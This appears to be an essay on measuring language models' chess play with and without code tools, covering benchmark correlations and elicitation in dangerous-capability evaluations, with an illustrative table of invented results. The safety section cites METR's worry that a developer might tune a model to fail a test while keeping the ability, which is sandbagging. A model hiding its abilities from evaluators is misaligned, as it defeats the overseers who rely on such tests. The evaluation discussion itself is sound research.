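One view is that unaided scores are too low, because people want to know what a model can do in use, when it can usually run code and so do better. Evaluators who look for dangerous abilities take this view. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests advanced models, advises evaluators to give models at least step-by-step reasoning, a command line whose output they can read, and some way to manage long tasks.

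In its list of failures, METR counts difficulty with mental arithmetic or logic as a real limitation when the model has no alternative. It counts attempting the same work mentally "when this could be done in code" as a poor choice of method. By this standard, a weak chess move in a test without code shows a limit of the model, but when a compiler is available, the same move may show only that the model failed to use it.

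The claim that code lets models do better has good support in games with exact rules, such as Connect Four. But the model has to think of writing a solver, finish it in time and get the rules right. If it plays unaided whenever it has no working solver, then

expected score = p × s + (1 − p) × u

where u is its unaided score, s its score with a working solver, and p the probability that it produces one. Suppose a model decides to write a solver 75% of the time, finishes 80% of those it starts, and gets the rules right in 90% of those it finishes. Then p is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.54. If u is 0.20 and s is 0.90, the expected score is 0.58. The unaided score is far too low as a prediction, but 0.90 is far too high.

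Code can also lower a score, as it did for DeepSeek-V3 on the smallest Blocks World puzzle, because a model may rely on a faulty program. The claim that unaided scores are too low is therefore safest when it refers to what a model could do with suitable instructions. What the model will do when nobody mentions a program is a separate question. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) makes the same distinction for catastrophic actions, which a system may be capable of but unlikely to take.

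### Chess as a proxy for other reasoning

A second view is that unaided scores are useful because they exclude solvers. Nobody can write exact rules for deciding whether to settle a lawsuit or whom to hire, so a model has to reason about these decisions in text. If unaided chess uses the same reasoning, it can test how well a model handles problems that no program can encode.

Several makers of chess tests claim that chess measures reasoning in general. Kolasani and colleagues call it a worthy testbed, and Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, call it an ideal one for reasoning, modelling and abstraction. The blogger jonathan describes ChessBench as a window into what language models are becoming. Epoch AI is more cautious. It thinks chess has little broader significance, but that its puzzles plausibly measure spatial reasoning and planning. Extending these claims to lawsuits would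 require evidence that models that play better chess also judge lawsuits better.

Studies across benchmarks give some reason to expect a link. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two tests rank the models identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.79 across 12 benchmarks, using 96 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

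Factor analysis estimates how much of the variation in scores a few hidden quantities could explain. In Zhu's data, the leading factor accounts for 74.5% of the variation the tests share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the total variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

The pattern is weaker in *CogBattery* (2026), which compares 54 models with people on cognitive tasks. The leading component explains only 39% of the variance among the models. Working-memory tasks had a correlation of 0.076 among the models, compared with 0.317 in a group of people. Abilities that go together in people may not go together in models, so a model that plays chess well may lack the other abilities of a good human player.

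### How much of the agreement comes from progress over time

High correlations can arise simply because newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives this warning about tests whose results span several years. The standard correction for two tests, x and y, and release date, d, is

correlation with date removed = (r_xy − r_xd × r_yd) / √((1 − r_xd²)(1 − r_yd²))

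where each r is the ordinary correlation between the two quantities named. Suppose chess and legal reasoning correlate at 0.73, and each correlates with release date at 0.70. The correction gives 0.24/0.51, or 0.47. If each correlates with date at 0.85, the result is about 0.03, and almost nothing of the original link remains.

Zhu made a similar correction for all 12 benchmarks. The leading factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so its true size is uncertain. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, also finds that the dominant factor in an older collection of results appears to be mostly a proxy for a model's parameter count. According to Zhu, removing the effect of model size in that collection lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Some general ability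 probably remains after these corrections, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

### What is known about chess in particular

Zhu's benchmarks cover professional tasks, academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions, but not chess. Kolasani and colleagues compared LLM Chess with LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and found a correlation of 0.686 with a p-value of 0.0888. In a standard two-sided test, those figures correspond to about seven models. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about −0.14 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be very strong or zero. Programming is also a poor example of reasoning that can't be written as a program.

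On the Lichess Classical list, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct outranks GPT-5.6 Sol, even though GPT-5.6 Sol solves most of the hardest FrontierMath problems. Anyone who judged the two models' reasoning by their chess would be badly wrong.

*lmgame-Bench* compares eight models' results in games with their results on 20 other benchmarks. Results in the puzzle games Sokoban and Tetris were closest to those in mathematics and coding, while results in a text-heavy courtroom game were closer to those on language tests. The researchers also trained a model on Sokoban and Tetris, and it improved at other games, at Blocks World and at WebShop, a simulated shopping task. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed one skill and saw others improve. But the training covered only those two games, and a computer can check the answers in all of these tasks.

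Researchers could directly test whether adding unaided chess scores to a general average of test scores better predicts expert ratings of models' legal or medical advice, using models released at about the same time. Zhu used this approach to predict each professional-work benchmark from the other 11 tests. A simple average of those tests accounted for 77% of the variation and a three-factor representation for 81%, although the simple average did better with some prediction methods. Using Epoch AI's index as the general average would need care because it includes Epoch AI's chess puzzles.

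Until someone does this, the case for chess as a proxy is weak. A high unaided score is a reason to expect a model to be fairly capable in general, but the model's release date may be nearly as informative.

### Programming as a separate ability

A third view is that a score with code measures something different, so it is neither a better nor a worse measure of reasoning. The strength of an engine that a model writes depends on programming skill and on search methods published decades ago. Shojaee and colleagues made this argument when they compared the Tower of Hanoi to an integration exam, and ARC Prize regards results with code as the joint performance of a model and its tools.

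The statistical evidence is mixed. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, but some of its correlations rest on as few as five models. Among 19 models with complete results on five tests, including HumanEval, a single component explains 90% of the variation. Command-line tasks did not form a separate group in Zhu's data either. Two abilities can correlate and still be different, just as height and weight are, so these figures cannot settle whether the abilities are distinct.

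A better objection is that choosing and building a tool takes reasoning. By any ordinary standard, o4-mini was reasoning when it found and replaced its faulty plan for River Crossing, but writing the well-known Tower of Hanoi function may be little more than recall. How much reasoning a model shows by writing a solver therefore depends on how much of the solution it already knew.

Unaided play also seems to mix reasoning with memory, since gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had trouble with puzzles that followed strange sequences of moves. A model without a computer can't run an engine, but it can still use the games and opening theory it learned in training.

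### Five difficult cases

Suppose a model carries out minimax in its reasoning text, listing moves, replies and scores. This is unaided play because no program runs, but an engine uses the same method. At 40 tokens a position, an ideal alpha-beta search of two half-moves takes 69 positions and about 2,800 tokens, so a model could do it on every move. If the objection to engines is that they use a textbook algorithm, it applies here as well. The remaining difference is that the model has to calculate accurately, a real but narrow skill that a computer makes unnecessary.

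Queen, the language model with an engine's network built in, runs no code but still gets most of its chess knowledge from a component made for chess. Its rating is a fair measure of what its users get, but it is almost no evidence of how Queen would reason about anything else, so the proxy argument fails completely for Queen.

If Stockfish is already on the computer, a model can earn a very high rating with a few commands. Nearly every capable model would get about the same result, so the test would no longer distinguish between them. The rating would still be accurate in one practical sense, because a person who asks this system for a chess move will get an excellent one.

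An unaided score on a new game with stated rules is better evidence of general reasoning than a score on ordinary chess, because the model cannot rely on remembered openings. A solver written for the new game is also better evidence of programming, because the model cannot download a finished engine. The stated rules still give it everything it needs to write one. Gemini 2.5 Pro faced nearly this task with generalised chess, though researchers supplied the search.

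When a player must discover the rules, as in ARC-AGI-3, programming cannot replace the first stage of reasoning. The model has to experiment, guess what the controls do and revise its guesses before it can write a useful solver, as GPT-6 Astra did in the maze game with guards. ARC-AGI-3 is the closest of the five cases to an open-ended problem, but somebody has to program the rules of any computer game, so no game can fully stand in for a question whose rules nobody knows.

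### Consequences for safety evaluation

A model's score without tools is a lower bound on the best score it can achieve with them, apart from chance and leaked answers, because it can always choose not to use the tools. The score with tools may be much higher, so if a model fails at a dangerous task unaided, an evaluator cannot conclude that it would also fail with a command line.

Evaluators try to draw out a model's full ability, a process they call elicitation. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, they may significantly underestimate a model without it. The protocol cites research in which the gains matched those from using five to 20 times as much training compute. Its techniques include giving the model access to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet.

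METR gives three reasons for the effort. Someone could steal or modify the model and improve it, users of a widely available model will try many approaches, and a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the test without removing the underlying ability. METR says evaluators should fix superficial failures, such as a tool that crashes, and make an honest attempt to fix deeper ones on practice tasks. They should then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. METR describes these guidelines as informed guesses that it has not yet tested in a full evaluation.

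Careful elicitation raises the lower bound on a model's ability, but the score is still only a lower bound, because another team might find a better method. METR addresses this with a safety margin that allows for improvements the evaluators did not find. Ruling out a dangerous ability requires the score plus the margin to be below the level of concern.

Too much tuning can inflate a score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results on another. It suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result. For a set of 100 chess puzzles, that might leave 25 for the final test. If a model solved about half of those, its score would have a 95% margin of error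 of about 20 percentage points, so the tester would need many more puzzles for a precise result.

The guidance focuses on automated tests of models and leaves most agent-specific problems to other documents, including a draft from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until the end of March 2026.

How much help an evaluator should give a model depends on the danger being tested. The AI Security Institute relates its results to the skills and resources of different attackers. An expert attacker could tell a model which algorithm to use, so an evaluator testing for that danger should give the model the same hint. That hint would invalidate a test of what a model might do on its own initiative.

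### A reporting scheme for chess

A single rating cannot answer all these questions, but a tester can report four results for the same model.

| Setting | What the model may use | What a high rating supports |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Text only | The model chooses good moves itself |
| Code without libraries | A compiler or interpreter, but no chess packages or network | The model can write a whole engine |
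| Code with libraries | Also a package that implements the rules of chess, but no engine | The model can write the search and evaluation |
| Network access | Also the internet, including existing engines | The model can get strong moves by some route |

The opponents, openings and time per move should be the same in every setting. The opponents should have known ratings, and some should be stronger than the model. In the settings with code, each attempt should have the same limit on preparation time. The finished engine should then play on a clean computer.

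The next table shows how a report might look. The numbers are invented, but the costs of unaided play and of writing an engine are close to those of real experiments. The model plays 100 games against an opponent rated 1800, and none are drawn. In each setting with code, it makes ten separate attempts at a solution and plays ten games with each.

| Setting | Who chose the method | Wins | Rating | Average preparation time | Average preparation cost | Cost per game |
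|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Model | 24 | 1600 | None | None | $1.50 |
| Code without libraries, asked only to win | Model | 48 | 1786 | 1.2 hours | $24 | $0.60 |
| Code without libraries, asked for an engine | Tester chose an engine, model chose its design | 64 | 1900 | 2 hours | $40 | Under $0.01 |
| Code with libraries, asked for an engine | Tester chose an engine, model chose its design | 76 | 2000 | 1 hour | $25 | Under $0.01 |
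| Network access, asked only to win | Model | 100 | No finite estimate | 5 minutes | $1 | Under $0.01 |

The two rows without libraries show why it matters who chose the method. In this example, when the tester asked the model to win, it wrote an engine in only six of the ten attempts. Those six averaged 64% and the other four averaged 24%, for 48% overall. The overall score is 16 points below 64% because the model didn't write an engine every time. Readers need both figures, since 64% alone would lead them to overestimate what the model does on its own, and 48% alone would lead them to underestimate what it can do for a user who asks for an engine.

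Testers can compare the costs of using an engine and playing unaided if they count preparation separately from play. An engine that costs $40 to write is more expensive than unaided play for a single game, but cheaper over 27 or more games. Testers should also report the unaided model's reasoning effort and token limit.

For the network setting, the report should include where the solver came from, on the scale from derived to downloaded. A solver recalled from memory is harder to trace than a downloaded one. On tasks that normally require debugging, METR treats a solution that works immediately as possible evidence of memorisation. This is now weak evidence for chess engines, because some of Acher and Jézéquel's agents produced working engines at the first attempt without any sign of copying.

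Every rating needs a margin of error, as in Kolasani and colleagues' results against Dragon. The usual formula gives about 70 points either way for the engine without libraries and 80 for the one with them. The 95% interval for the 100-point difference between them therefore runs from about −7 to 207, so the difference might be due to chance. Even that interval is too narrow, because ten games with the same engine share its faults. Ten attempts with ten games each are more informative than one engine playing 100 games, and the report should list the result of each attempt.
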